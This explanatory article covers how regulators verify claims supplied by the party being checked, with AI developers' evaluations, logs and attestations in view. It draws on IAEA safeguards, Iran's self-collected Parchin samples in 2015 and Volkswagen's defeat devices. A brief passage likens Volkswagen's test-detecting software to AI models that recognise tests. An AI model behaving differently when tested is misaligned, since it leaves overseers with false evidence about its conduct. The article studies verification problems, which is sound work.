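# Developer-supplied evidence and attestations in AI verification

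## Evidence supplied by the party being checked

Developer-supplied evidence is information about an AI system that comes from the company that built it. It includes safety test results, figures for the computing power used to build the system, records of what the company's machines did, and attestations, which are formal, usually signed statements that something is true. Regulators, customers and the public depend on this material because they can observe little of an AI company's work themselves. Verification is the attempt to establish whether such claims are true. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another.

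The difficulty is much older than AI. A tax office starts from the taxpayer's own return, and a drug regulator from trials that the manufacturer ran. Nuclear inspectors start from a government's own account of its uranium and plutonium, and they have had decades to learn what can go wrong. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts more than fifty years of international monitoring and over a dozen agreements with verification requirements. Most of the useful vocabulary comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safeguards are the inspections and accounting checks it uses to test whether states are keeping civilian nuclear material out of weapons.

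### Why inspectors accept it

Secrecy is the most obvious reason. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to safeguards. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the standard text for those agreements, which dates from 1972. Under that text, the IAEA must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and it may ask only for the minimum information its job requires. If a state considers the design of a plant especially sensitive, inspectors read the drawings on the state's premises and leave them there. AI companies and their governments have similar worries. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that even the location or size of a computing facility could reveal other strategic information. Secrecy is negotiable, though. Nearly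 all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union, as Baker notes, even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

The 1972 text also directs the IAEA to save money and time by using random sampling, concentrating on the stages of the fuel cycle closest to weapons material, and avoiding unnecessary duplication of the state's own accounting. As a result, even the inspector's own estimate of the material missing from a plant depends partly on the operator's numbers. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), the inspector measures a random sample of the items in a group, then scales the result up using the total that the operator declared. If the inspector measured nothing in a group, the operator's figure is used directly.

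Sometimes only the party being checked can reach the evidence. For example, the IAEA may want samples from a hot cell, a shielded chamber in which staff handle highly radioactive material by remote manipulator. The plant operator collects, handles and packages the samples while an inspector directs the work. An AI developer is in a comparable position because it usually controls both the system and the machines that run it. But some claims are beyond even the developer's ability to prove. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that methods for reading a model's inner workings are still too weak to verify those workings reliably to anyone else.

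### Correct and complete

A declaration is a statement by the party being checked about what it has, did or found. Nuclear declarations can be very detailed. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the inventory lists that plants must submit, which give the type, quantity, form and exact location of all nuclear material on site.

IAEA guidance for its member states distinguishes between correct and complete declarations of nuclear material. A declaration is correct if it accurately describes the material it lists, and complete if it lists all the material the state should have declared. A government that accurately reports three stores of uranium but omits a fourth has made a correct but incomplete declaration.

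Inspectors test correctness and completeness differently. To test correctness, they visit the site, weigh or measure some of the items on a list, and compare the results with the operator's values. The usual figure is the operator's value minus the inspector's value, divided by the operator's value. Statisticians then test whether ordinary measurement error could explain the difference. To test completeness, inspectors have no list to work from and must look for something that may not exist, without being told where to look.

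For two decades the system was much better at checking whether declarations were correct than whether they were complete. The IAEA has acknowledged that material accounting was reliable for declared material, but that until the early 1990s the agency had limited means of judging completeness. In 1991 the IAEA uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, which the US Department of Energy (2021) places at the start of a series of reforms. In February 1992 the IAEA's governing board affirmed that the agency had both the right and the duty to verify completeness as well as correctness. A 1997 model agreement, the Additional Protocol, gave inspectors wider access to information and places in the states that accepted it.

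Baker finds that the older system, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although every weapons programme involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. He finds no known major failure of the strengthened system, but a secret plant that nobody ever found would not appear in the record.

The IAEA addresses the completeness problem by comparing sources the state controls with sources it does not. It sorts its information into what the state reports, what the agency gathers through its own inspections and analysis, and everything else, including satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and tips from other governments. Krawec credits this cross-checking with making the system work. The agency promises only credible assurance, not certainty, and words its findings accordingly. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards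 strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 31 states had a full safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol at the end of 2024, and for these the IAEA concluded that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) records that in the report for 2025 the agency reached the stronger conclusion, that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use, for 75 states, and was still evaluating 63 others that had accepted both agreements. Because inspectors lacked access, the agency could reach no conclusion that year even about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities.

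### Chain of custody

Inspectors often look for undeclared activity by collecting soil or wiping dust and residue from surfaces. A laboratory then analyses these environmental samples for traces of past work. A single particle a few thousandths of a millimetre across can be informative, but it can also mislead inspectors if someone carried it in on their clothing.

The chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence and how they protected it, from collection to analysis. Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample* describes the normal case, in which IAEA inspectors bring packaged kits that staff have assembled in a clean room, and wipe the surfaces themselves. The inspectors work in pairs, with one handling the cloth and the other assisting without touching it. Before they go in, they swipe their own hands and clothes, which later shows whether they carried anything into the building.

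Each of these steps protects the link between a piece of cloth and a particular wall. If that link fails, the laboratory can analyze the cloth perfectly and still not know where it came from. This is why it mattered so much that Iranian technicians took the samples at the Parchin military site in 2015. Accounting checks have the same weakness, because an inspector can accurately measure the wrong item. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing nuclear material from another plant for the length of the inspection and replacing fuel assemblies with dummies.

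### Regimes that report and regimes that check

Many arms control agreements have no inspectors. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 by the oversight they provide. The strongest level is verified compliance, in which an independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states say. Next is demonstrated compliance, in which states report on themselves and nobody checks. Below that are treaties that offer only consultation, in which a party can raise a concern but no binding procedure follows. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight.

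The group of agreements with independent verification has also stopped growing. It gained 17 new agreements in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026.

I would not lean too hard on the exact numbers.

The classification came out of a two-day research event, and it counts major and minor treaties equally. "Independent" also covers different arrangements. IAEA inspectors work for an international body, whereas under the later missile treaties American and Soviet (then Russian) inspectors checked each other. The basic division still holds. Verified regimes also start from declarations, but someone with access then tests them against evidence that the declaring party did not supply.

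Much of what AI developers publish is reporting. They usually release a new model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities, its risks and how it was tested. Krawec compares these cards to an IAEA scheme under which states voluntarily report more than their agreements require. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that rules in the European Union, the United States and China include self-reporting by developers, but that outside oversight is still needed. Omissions are also hard to identify in a system card when no rule sets what it should contain, whereas a nuclear declaration is incomplete if it leaves out anything the safeguards agreement covers.

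### What AI developers hand over

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a huge collection of numbers, called weights, and only in small part from rules that a programmer wrote. Companies closely guard the files that store the weights, because anyone who copies those files has, for most purposes, copied the model.

Training sets a model's weights. Computers repeatedly run the model on vast amounts of text or other data, measure its errors, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce those errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. It is calculated by multiplying three figures that the company holds: the number of chips, the operations each chip performed per second, and the number of seconds each ran.

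An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A tester might give the model 500 chemistry questions and count the right answers, or put it in a simulated office job and check whether it stays within its instructions. The score applies only to the version tested and the conditions of the test, so if the company adjusts the weights the following week, the score is for a model it no longer offers.

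A log is a computer system's record of what it did and when. It is ordinarily just a file, and whoever runs the machine can often edit it or turn logging off. People still tend to trust logs because they look impersonal.

Two tools from cryptography help detect tampering. The first is a hash, a short string of characters that a fixed formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and if the formula is sound, nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A company can therefore publish the hash of its model's weights while keeping the weights secret. If it later gives an inspector a file, the inspector can recompute the hash to check whether it is the file that was originally hashed. A match does not show that the company hashed the right file in the first place.

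A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one secret and one public. The signer uses the secret key to compute a code from a file, and anyone with the public key can check the code. If it matches, the file has not changed since the holder of the secret key signed it, provided that the key stayed secret and the mathematics is sound. In hardware attestation, a chip uses its own key to sign statements about the software it is running. A signature shows who made a statement, but the statement can still be false.

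### Five questions

The same questions apply to a cloth from a military site and to a table of test scores.

1. Who chose what to measure? Whoever picks the test may pick one that the subject is sure to pass.
2. Who collected the evidence? The collector decides where to wipe, when to start recording and which run to keep.
3. What ties the evidence to the thing it describes? It may be a seal, a witness, a hash, or only somebody's word.
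4. Who analysed it? Raw results need interpreting, and the analyst may have an interest in the answer.
5. What could be missing? This is the completeness problem, and it covers both what the party left out and what it removed beforehand.

Suppose a buyer asks a seller three hundred miles away for proof that a used car's engine is sound. The seller offers an oil test, in which a laboratory measures the tiny metal particles that an engine sheds as it wears. The laboratory is independent and very good, so the buyer trusts the analysis. But the seller chose to test the engine and not the gearbox. The seller also drew the oil alone, and only a handwritten label connects the bottle to the car. The oil could have come from a neighbour's newer car. Or it could have come from the right car after an oil change the week before, which would have removed most of the metal.

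A better laboratory would not help with any of this. The buyer could establish where the sample came from by paying a local mechanic to draw the oil and note the chassis number, but would still have questions about the oil change and the gearbox.

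## Parchin, 2015: Iran takes the samples

In September 2015 the IAEA relied on Iran to collect evidence of what had happened inside one building at Parchin, a military complex about 30 kilometres southeast of Tehran. Iranian technicians wiped surfaces in the building with cloths, which the agency's experts analysed. Most of the argument that followed was about the steps before the cloths reached the laboratory. The argument was heated because the US Congress had spent that summer debating whether to block a nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers.

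### The suspected chamber

An implosion bomb uses ordinary explosives to squeeze a core of uranium or plutonium. The pressure has to arrive evenly from all sides, so weapon designers run hydrodynamic tests, in which they squeeze a stand-in core of another dense material and record the shock with very fast instruments. They can run these tests in the open or inside a strong chamber that contains the blast and debris.

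The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) sets out what the agency suspected. Other governments had given it satellite images and other information indicating that Iran installed a large cylinder at Parchin in 2000 and then put up a building around it. The cylinder matched a foreign explosives expert's published design for a chamber that could contain the detonation of up to 70 kilograms of high explosive. According to the same information, Iran used the building until late 2003. Iran confirmed that the expert had been in the country between 1996 and 2001, but said the work concerned nanodiamonds, which can be made with explosives.

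Inspectors had already visited Parchin in 2005, when Iran divided the complex into four sectors and let them choose one and visit any building in it. Arms Control Law's *Reviewing Parchin* (2015) quotes this account from Olli Heinonen, who led the IAEA's safeguards department at the time. The 2005 samples showed nothing suspicious, but the inspectors had not gone to the building that later mattered. The agency received information about explosive tests there only after the 2005 sampling.

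Some experts doubted that the chamber had ever existed. Kelley (2015), in *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?*, estimated that it would have weighed about 200 tonnes and sat inside a 700-tonne block of reinforced concrete. Few countries can make a steel vessel that large, and nobody had published a photograph of this one. Breaking it up would have required dozens of workers and produced many truckloads of debris, and satellite images should have shown this work. Kelley also pointed out that one of the experiments the IAEA described, setting off a hemisphere of explosive from many points at once, uses no uranium, so traces of uranium at Parchin would not prove that this experiment had taken place.

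### Three and a half years of building work

The IAEA first asked to visit the building in February 2012, and Iran refused. Commercial satellite images then showed extensive work there. According to the IAEA, Iran appeared to cover the main building with a shroud, remove or refurbish its outer walls, and replace part of its roof. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building. Five other buildings or structures nearby were demolished, and machines scraped and landscaped the ground over a wide area.

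Inspectors call it site sanitization when someone cleans, rebuilds or removes things at a location before an inspection in order to remove evidence. AFP's *Iran took samples for IAEA at suspect military site* (2015) reports that Iran said the work was needed to repair a road damaged by floods. That might explain new paving, but probably not new walls and a new roof.

There were other innocent interpretations of the work at the site. Arms Control Law's *Paving, Penetrators and the Parchin Probe* (2013) argued that the paving would not defeat an inspection. Useful samples come mostly from inside buildings, because natural uranium in soil makes outdoor results hard to interpret. There was also still plenty of undisturbed ground beside the building. This is a fair point about the paving, but it offers little reassurance about the interior. Kelley noticed that Iran had worked on only some sides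 of the building, which seemed an odd way to remove contamination, and guessed that Iran was testing how good the agency's intelligence was.

The work was still going on when Iran agreed to the sampling. The Wisconsin Project's *Parchin* notes that in August 2015 the IAEA reported vehicles, probable construction materials and a small new extension at the site.

### The arrangement of July 2015

Iran and the six powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015. It offered sanctions relief in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. On the same day, Iran and the IAEA signed a "Road-map" for settling the remaining questions about past weapons work by the end of the year. A separate, confidential arrangement covered Parchin.

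On 19 August the Associated Press reported that Iran would be allowed to use its own inspectors there, in a story that appeared as The Christian Science Monitor's *UN to let Iran inspect alleged nuke work site, news service reports*. The agency's reporter had seen a draft of the arrangement and had permission to transcribe it, but not to keep a copy. The transcript that the Associated Press published, of a draft dated 11 July, contains these terms:

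- Iran would provide photographs and videos of agreed locations, "taking into account military concerns".
- Iran would provide seven environmental samples from points inside one building, and would also sample two points outside the Parchin complex.
- The IAEA would "ensure the technical authenticity" of this work. Iran would use its own "authenticated equipment", to the agency's specifications, together with the agency's containers and seals.
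- The head of the IAEA would afterwards make a public visit as a guest of the Iranian government, accompanied by the deputy for safeguards.
- The two sides would hold a one-day technical meeting about Parchin.

A container and seal protect a sample only once it is inside. The earlier steps of choosing a patch of wall and wiping it depended on Iranian staff and equipment, and the draft gives no method for authenticating either. It also does not specify where the inspectors would be. Even the number seven is ambiguous, since a "sample" could mean one cloth or a bag of several.

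The status of the text was disputed from the start. Two anonymous officials told the Associated Press that it did not differ from the final agreement. Three weeks later, Reuters described it as an early draft that remained unconfirmed, and noted that the Associated Press had revised its story several times. The transcript's opening line also misnames the country as the "Islamic State of Iran", although the signature block has the correct name. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, was legally bound to keep the arrangement confidential. In *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin* (2015), he rejected the suggestion that the agency had handed inspections to Iran and called the arrangements "technically sound". But the Wisconsin Project observed that the agency never disputed that the draft was genuine.

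Later events matched the draft in several respects. Iranian technicians took the samples, and Amano toured the site afterwards with the deputy for safeguards, Tero Varjoranta. The draft was therefore probably close to the final text. This does not confirm the number of samples, which the IAEA's final report omits.

### How swipe sampling normally works

Taking a swipe sample is simple. In *Environmental Sampling in Iran*, Rauf describes the usual routine from experience as a senior IAEA official. Each kit holds six sterile cloths in a sterile plastic bag. Inspectors rub the cloths over walls, drains, machinery and cracks, then put all six back in the bag. They fill three, four or more bags at each location and seal them on the spot.

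The bags then go to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Staff open them in a sterile room and move the cloths into new bags labelled only with numbers. The IAEA analyses one set of cloths itself and sends two or three more sets to outside laboratories. In 2015, it picked these laboratories at random from a network of 18 in nine countries. All the results must match before the agency reports whether uranium or plutonium is present.

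This arrangement makes it hard for a laboratory to skew a result, because its staff do not know which country the cloth came from and cannot predict who else will check it. The duplicate sets also help to catch accidents. If one laboratory contaminates its cloths, its results should differ from the others'.

According to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*, the agency's clean laboratory handles 400 samples a year and uses air filters and air showers to keep outside dust away from them. Electron microscopes find individual particles, and mass spectrometers, which sort atoms by weight, can detect billionths of a gram. Uranium has several isotopes, which differ in weight. The lighter isotope that sustains a chain reaction makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, so a higher share means that someone has enriched it.

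Traces are also hard to remove. In a report carried by The Fiji Times, Stephan Vogt, the head of the clean laboratory, compared them to the splatter that cooking always leaves around a kitchen, however careful the cook is. Rauf wrote that no state could be confident of erasing every sign of nuclear material from a place where it had used any.

### Who was in the room

In early September two Western diplomats told Reuters that IAEA inspectors would be physically present at Parchin. Iranians would hold the sampling cloths, mixed teams would do the work, and cameras would record it. One of the diplomats called this a compromise that let Iran save face while the agency kept to its requirements.

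Iran later gave a different account. On 21 September Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, said Iranian experts had taken the samples "in the absence of IAEA inspectors", AFP reported. Sharafedin and Wilkin report in *Iranian Nuclear Experts Take Parchin Samples Without IAEA* that Kamalvandi also said the experts had followed regulations and standards, and that he did not rule out inspectors attending future sampling.

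Amano acknowledged to the press in Vienna the same day that Iranians had done the swiping (*IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*). He said the agency could nonetheless confirm "the integrity of the sampling process and the authenticity of the samples", and that the work had taken place under the agency's "responsibility and monitoring".

The diplomats' version did not hold up, but the two statements are compatible. Amano did not claim that an inspector had been in the building, and Kamalvandi did not deny that inspectors had watched from somewhere else.

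Varjoranta listed the safeguards at the same press conference, which the Los Angeles Times covered in *UN agency*. Video and still cameras had recorded the sampling, and GPS had tracked its location. The IAEA had agreed to the locations, carried out a risk assessment, had unnamed reviewers examine the process, and checked that the Iranians followed the procedure step by step. Varjoranta said that inspected countries had used their own nationals to take samples in more than 40 earlier cases.

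It was never made public whether inspectors watched the sampling on a live feed. Heinonen, writing in the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site*, described another possibility. The Iranians might first have filmed the interior and handed over the files. The inspectors would then have told them where to wipe, and received a second set of videos along with the cloths. Under that arrangement, inspectors could not have stopped a technician to ask for a different corner, as they could with a live feed. If they saw a problem on the recording, they would have had to ask for the work to be redone.

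### Does it matter whose hands hold the cloth?

Ed Royce, who chaired the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, said, "International inspections should be done by international inspectors. Period." The White House replied that it trusted the IAEA's technical plans. Specialists made better arguments than either, but they were not all discussing the same procedure.

Cheryl Rofer's *How the AP Got the Iran Inspections Story Wrong* (2015) defended sampling by Iranians most directly. Rofer had spent 35 years at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and had worked on environmental sampling. If the IAEA designs the sampling plan and controls the chain of custody, Rofer argued, "it doesn't matter whose hands take the samples". An untrustworthy person can be relied on to carry out a step if the surrounding procedure leaves no room to cheat.

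Rofer also described how inspectors might oversee the work from a distance. On the morning of the sampling, they would go shopping with the Iranians for shrink-wrapped memory cards and a small, distinctive object such as a toy. Both sides would watch the cards go into the cameras, then close the cameras with tamper-evident seals. The inspectors would travel as near to the site as Iran allowed, while the Iranians went on to the building. The object would have to appear in every photograph, and the cameras might also send out live video and GPS coordinates. Afterward, the inspectors would take the cameras and samples, check the seals and go through the pictures with the Iranians.

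Each element ties the pictures to a time or a place. New cards contain no old footage, and a toy bought that morning cannot appear in a photograph from the previous month. Varjoranta's list suggests that the agency used similar measures, though no published account shows how closely they matched Rofer's sketch. Rofer also thought the Associated Press draft was probably an early outline, because an agreement of this type would need a detailed sampling plan and the draft did not even mention one.

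The other two prominent defences assumed that inspectors would be present during the sampling. Rauf wrote that sampling by Iranians would be unusual but "by no means technically compromising" if it took place in the inspectors' physical presence and direct line of sight. Iran also had a scientific reason to take the samples itself, since Rauf noted that traces on inspectors' clothes had caused contamination in a few cases elsewhere.

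Hibbs and Shea (2015) acknowledged in *No, Iran is Not Allowed to Inspect Itself* that they did not know the precise terms, but they expected Iranian staff to wipe surfaces "under close observation by IAEA inspectors", who would choose the exact spots and supply the kits. Each side would analyse its own set of cloths, and a third set would stay under joint seal in case the results disagreed. The duplicates would also protect Iran, since its own laboratory could show whether anyone had planted evidence or altered a cloth on the way to Vienna.

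These are good arguments for a procedure that apparently was not followed. Rauf, Hibbs and Shea's points about the laboratories still apply, because the laboratory stage did not depend on who had been at Parchin. But they trusted the sample collection because an inspector would be watching from a few metres away. Iran then said that no inspector had been there, and only Rofer's argument applied to what Iran described.

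Heinonen, the best-known critic, argued in a report that the Wisconsin Project quotes that inspectors must protect the whole chain of verification, including by being physically present where samples are collected. The 40 earlier cases did not persuade Heinonen, who knew of no other country under investigation for possible weapons work that had collected its own samples. This objection is strong because a procedure's success in 40 places where nobody has much reason to cheat is little evidence of how it will work where somebody does.

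The precedents the Wisconsin Project examined also differed from Parchin. Under a 2004 agreement, Brazil hid its centrifuges from inspectors at an enrichment plant but let them see the surrounding pipes and gave them full access to the points where material entered and left. South Africa filmed the destruction of its nuclear test shafts in 1993 without inspectors present, but an IAEA team assessed the site beforehand and returned afterwards to confirm the result. There was little precedent for keeping inspectors off a site completely while they monitored the work remotely.

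Heinonen also worried that Parchin would probably become the standard for access to other military sites in Iran. In *Revisiting Parchin*, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2017) at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, later argued that the IAEA had accepted inadequate rules under political pressure and for fear of derailing the nuclear deal. They wrote that the arrangement had then made it harder for the agency to go back to Parchin.

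Being on site also lets people notice things. Amano and Varjoranta entered the building on 20 September and found it empty, with signs of recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section and a ventilation system that looked incomplete. An inspector with a sampling kit might have wanted to wipe around that floor, but the Iranians had already taken the samples.

### What the laboratories found

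Iran told the IAEA that the building had always been used to store chemicals for making explosives. The samples did not support this. In its final assessment of 2 December 2015, the IAEA reported finding no explosive compounds or their ingredients that would indicate long-term storage.

The negative result does not support Iran's account of the building, but it does not by itself support the agency's either. Detonating explosives there might also have left explosive residue, and a thorough renovation could have removed the traces of either use.

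In a footnote, the IAEA reported that the cloths also contained two particles that appeared to be natural uranium chemically modified by people. "Natural" refers to the mix of isotopes, so the uranium had not been enriched, but its chemical form suggested processing. The agency judged that two particles were too few to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material.

Satellite images contributed more. At a meeting on 14 October, Iran challenged the agency's images with an aerial photograph of its own. The IAEA then obtained more images from several sources, at least one of them commercial, and these supported the earlier indications of a large cylindrical object at the location in the summer of 2000. Iran could not alter these images, which others had taken twelve years before it refurbished the building in 2012.

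The IAEA concluded that the evidence as a whole did not support Iran's statements about the building. The cylinder was no longer there, and the work Iran had carried out since February 2012 had "seriously undermined the Agency's ability to conduct effective verification".

### Authenticity, sufficiency and what was left to find

The public dispute over "self-inspection" conflated three questions: whether the samples were authentic, whether there were enough of them, and whether the building still held any evidence.

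The results are some evidence that the samples were authentic. They contained uranium and lacked the chemicals that would have supported Iran's storage story. If the technicians had secretly substituted clean cloths, the laboratories would probably have found no uranium. If the technicians had wanted to support the storage story, they would have made sure the cloths carried traces of those chemicals. Nobody has produced evidence of a switch, but the results do not show that the technicians wiped every spot thoroughly, and the public still has to take the agency's word for the video and the GPS records.

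The critics have the better case on the separate question of whether the samples were enough. If the draft is accurate, the exercise inside Parchin consisted only of seven samples from one building. Rofer, who defended the arrangement, noted that paint chips or cores drilled from a wall may reveal more than swipes. Hibbs and Shea thought inspectors should ask Iran to strip off any new surfaces to expose the old ones. Neither the draft nor the final assessment mentions any of these methods.

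The two particles were a reason to take more samples, but the agency apparently did not. In *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016), a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, Heinonen explained that the agency's normal next step after an inconclusive finding is to ask for clarification or take more samples. None of the agency's reports up to that point indicated that it had done either. The IAEA's governing board had closed its consideration of Iran's past weapons work on 15 December 2015, less than two weeks after the final assessment.

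The state of the building was probably the largest problem. No chain of custody could have solved it, because inspectors taking the samples themselves in September 2015 would have faced the same refurbished interior. Rofer had pointed out a month before the sampling that if the tests found no uranium or explosives, there would be no way to tell whether the experiments had never happened or Iran had cleaned up successfully. Even a positive result would be ambiguous, because other work at a military test site could have left the same residues.

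In an earlier case, Iran bulldozed a site in Tehran called Lavisan-Shian before inspectors could visit, but the IAEA later found uranium particles on vacuum equipment that had been stored there (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). That finding and the two particles at Parchin support Rauf's point that a state cannot count on erasing everything. However, sanitization can still work if the trace it leaves is too small for inspectors to interpret.

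On this view, the delay from February 2012 to September 2015 did more harm than having Iranians take the swipe samples. The agency might well have learned more from an early visit with imperfect sampling than from a late one with perfect sampling.

### Evidence that came out later

American officials drew a firmer conclusion than the IAEA. Solomon reported in the Wall Street Journal in June 2016 that the Obama administration considered the particles consistent with other evidence linking Parchin to a past weapons programme (*Uranium Provides New Clue on Iran's Past Nuclear Arms Work*). The finding did not change US intelligence's view that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003. A senior official told the Journal that the particles "by themselves don't definitively prove anything" (quoted in iHLS, *Uranium Particles Could Suggest to Iranian Nuclear Program*). The administration relied on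 other information, which it did not publish. Iranian officials said there would be no repeat visit.

On 30 April 2018, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israel had seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents from Tehran. The archive contained some 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on compact discs, including photographs of a large explosives chamber inside a building that the documents call Taleghan 1.

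Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2018), in *New Information about the Parchin Site*, compared these photographs with commercial satellite images of the suspect building and listed nine shared features, including two vent stacks, a row of windows, a manhole and a grey access door. The chamber in the photographs also sat slightly east of the building's centre line, as did the object in a satellite image from 2000. They concluded that Iran had falsely denied that there was a chamber in the building.

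One document relevant to the uranium describes a test in the chamber on 15 February 2003, after which someone in protective clothing took samples near the point of the explosion and from the floor by the door. The solid waste contained more uranium than the liquid, but still within the American safety limits that the Iranian safety manager used. Albright and colleagues think the test probably involved a neutron source made from uranium and deuterium, a device that starts the chain reaction in a bomb. This would explain natural uranium in the building without the multi-point experiments that Kelley had discussed. Iran seems to have done its own environmental sampling of the chamber twelve years before it did so for the IAEA.

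The archive's provenance is also a problem. The public saw only a selection chosen by Israel, a determined opponent of the nuclear deal, and Albright and colleagues wrote that the IAEA still needed to vet the material fully. But anyone can repeat the comparison with the satellite images, and the match is detailed. If the photographs are genuine, Kelley was wrong about the chamber. Kelley's point about its size would then mean that Iran removed a huge object without anyone publicly reporting seeing it go.

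The documents also showed that a second building at the site, Taleghan 2, had contained a smaller explosives chamber and an X-ray machine for photographing the core of a device as it collapsed. Iran had altered that building too after 2012, and the IAEA had never been inside it, during the 2015 visit or at any other time.

The agency later found uranium particles at Turquzabad, a warehouse site in Tehran. FDD (2019) argued that this gave new reason to suspect the Parchin particles came from a covert weapons programme, and noted that Iran had still not explained them. In October 2024 an Israeli air strike destroyed Taleghan 2. Asked about it the following month, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said "we don't have any information that nuclear material was present", including in the past. That is consistent with the 2015 footnote, in which the agency judged the two particles insufficient,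 but Grossi did not mention them. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taleghan 2* (2024) found that the agency had not discussed Taleghan 1, where the Iranians took the samples, in any public report since December 2015.

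## Volkswagen and Flint: tests run by the regulated party

Iran's role in the sampling at Parchin attracted attention because it was unusual. In much everyday regulation, the regulated company or utility runs the tests and reports the results. In 2015 this arrangement failed in two American cases. Volkswagen had sold diesel cars that passed a laboratory test but polluted heavily on the road. In Flint, a Michigan city of about 100,000 people, the official figure for lead in drinking water fell below the federal threshold after the state had two high results removed.

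### How a diesel car passed

US law requires manufacturers to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their vehicles will meet emission limits, and an EPA certificate must cover every vehicle sold, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The evidence comes mainly from the manufacturer's own laboratory tests. The EPA repeats some of these tests, a step it calls confirmatory testing.

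In the laboratory, the car's wheels turn a set of rollers called a chassis dynamometer. A driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. Over the main schedule, the legal limit for the cars in this case was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, or about 0.04 grams per kilometre (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). These gases harm health and help to form smog.

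Regulators knew that one schedule could not represent all driving. Supplementary tests covered hard acceleration at high speed, and hot weather with the air conditioning on. Cars with at least 50,000 miles on them were also tested, but all these tests took place on rollers.

### Three cars on the road

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had found that diesel cars on European roads emitted, on average, four to seven times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired West Virginia University to test the emissions of diesel cars sold in the United States. The award was about $69,000, just over a third of the university's proposed budget, according to conference slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

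The engineers drove three cars with portable instruments on board. They had scanned each car for fault codes and found none, and they checked the portable instruments against laboratory ones. The five routes included a Los Angeles motorway, city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road.

Vehicle A emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and Vehicle B 5 to 20 times. Vehicle C stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The team also drove Vehicle B for nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but fell below the limit on flat stretches in cruise control at about 120 kilometres per hour. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens.

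Vehicles A and B then went to the California Air Resources Board's own certification laboratory. On the official schedule, Vehicle A emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre, about half the limit, and Vehicle B emitted 0.016, a little over a third of it. Volkswagen had no part in these measurements and the cars still passed, so having the regulator run the standard test would not have exposed the problem.

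If anything, the comparison favored the cars. The official schedule includes a cold start, when engines usually emit more nitrogen oxides, whereas the road tests began with warm engines.

The gap between road and laboratory did not by itself prove cheating. Earlier research had shown that one common type of exhaust treatment works poorly in slow traffic, when the exhaust is too cool. Thompson and colleagues also suspected that Vehicle A's treatment system became saturated while its soot filter was cleaning itself. They limited their conclusions to the three cars, which each had a different manufacturer or treatment technology. But Vehicle C's results showed that a diesel car could meet the American limit in most ordinary driving.

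### Software that recognised the test

DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the university's results prompted the EPA and California to investigate, and that they traced the excess emissions to the cars' software. The software detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. In normal driving the controls were less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Such software is known as a defeat device under American law and is banned.

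Software can recognise a fixed emissions test because the speeds follow a published schedule and the car stays in place. AI models that recognise tests raise a similar problem.

The known scale of the deception grew over several months. The EPA's first notice, on 18 September 2015, covered about 482,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. A second notice in November covered certain 3.0-litre models from 2014 on, which emitted up to nine times the limit. Later that month, Volkswagen officials told the EPA that every 3.0-litre diesel model the company had sold in the United States since 2009 contained a defeat device. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the final total at about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016.

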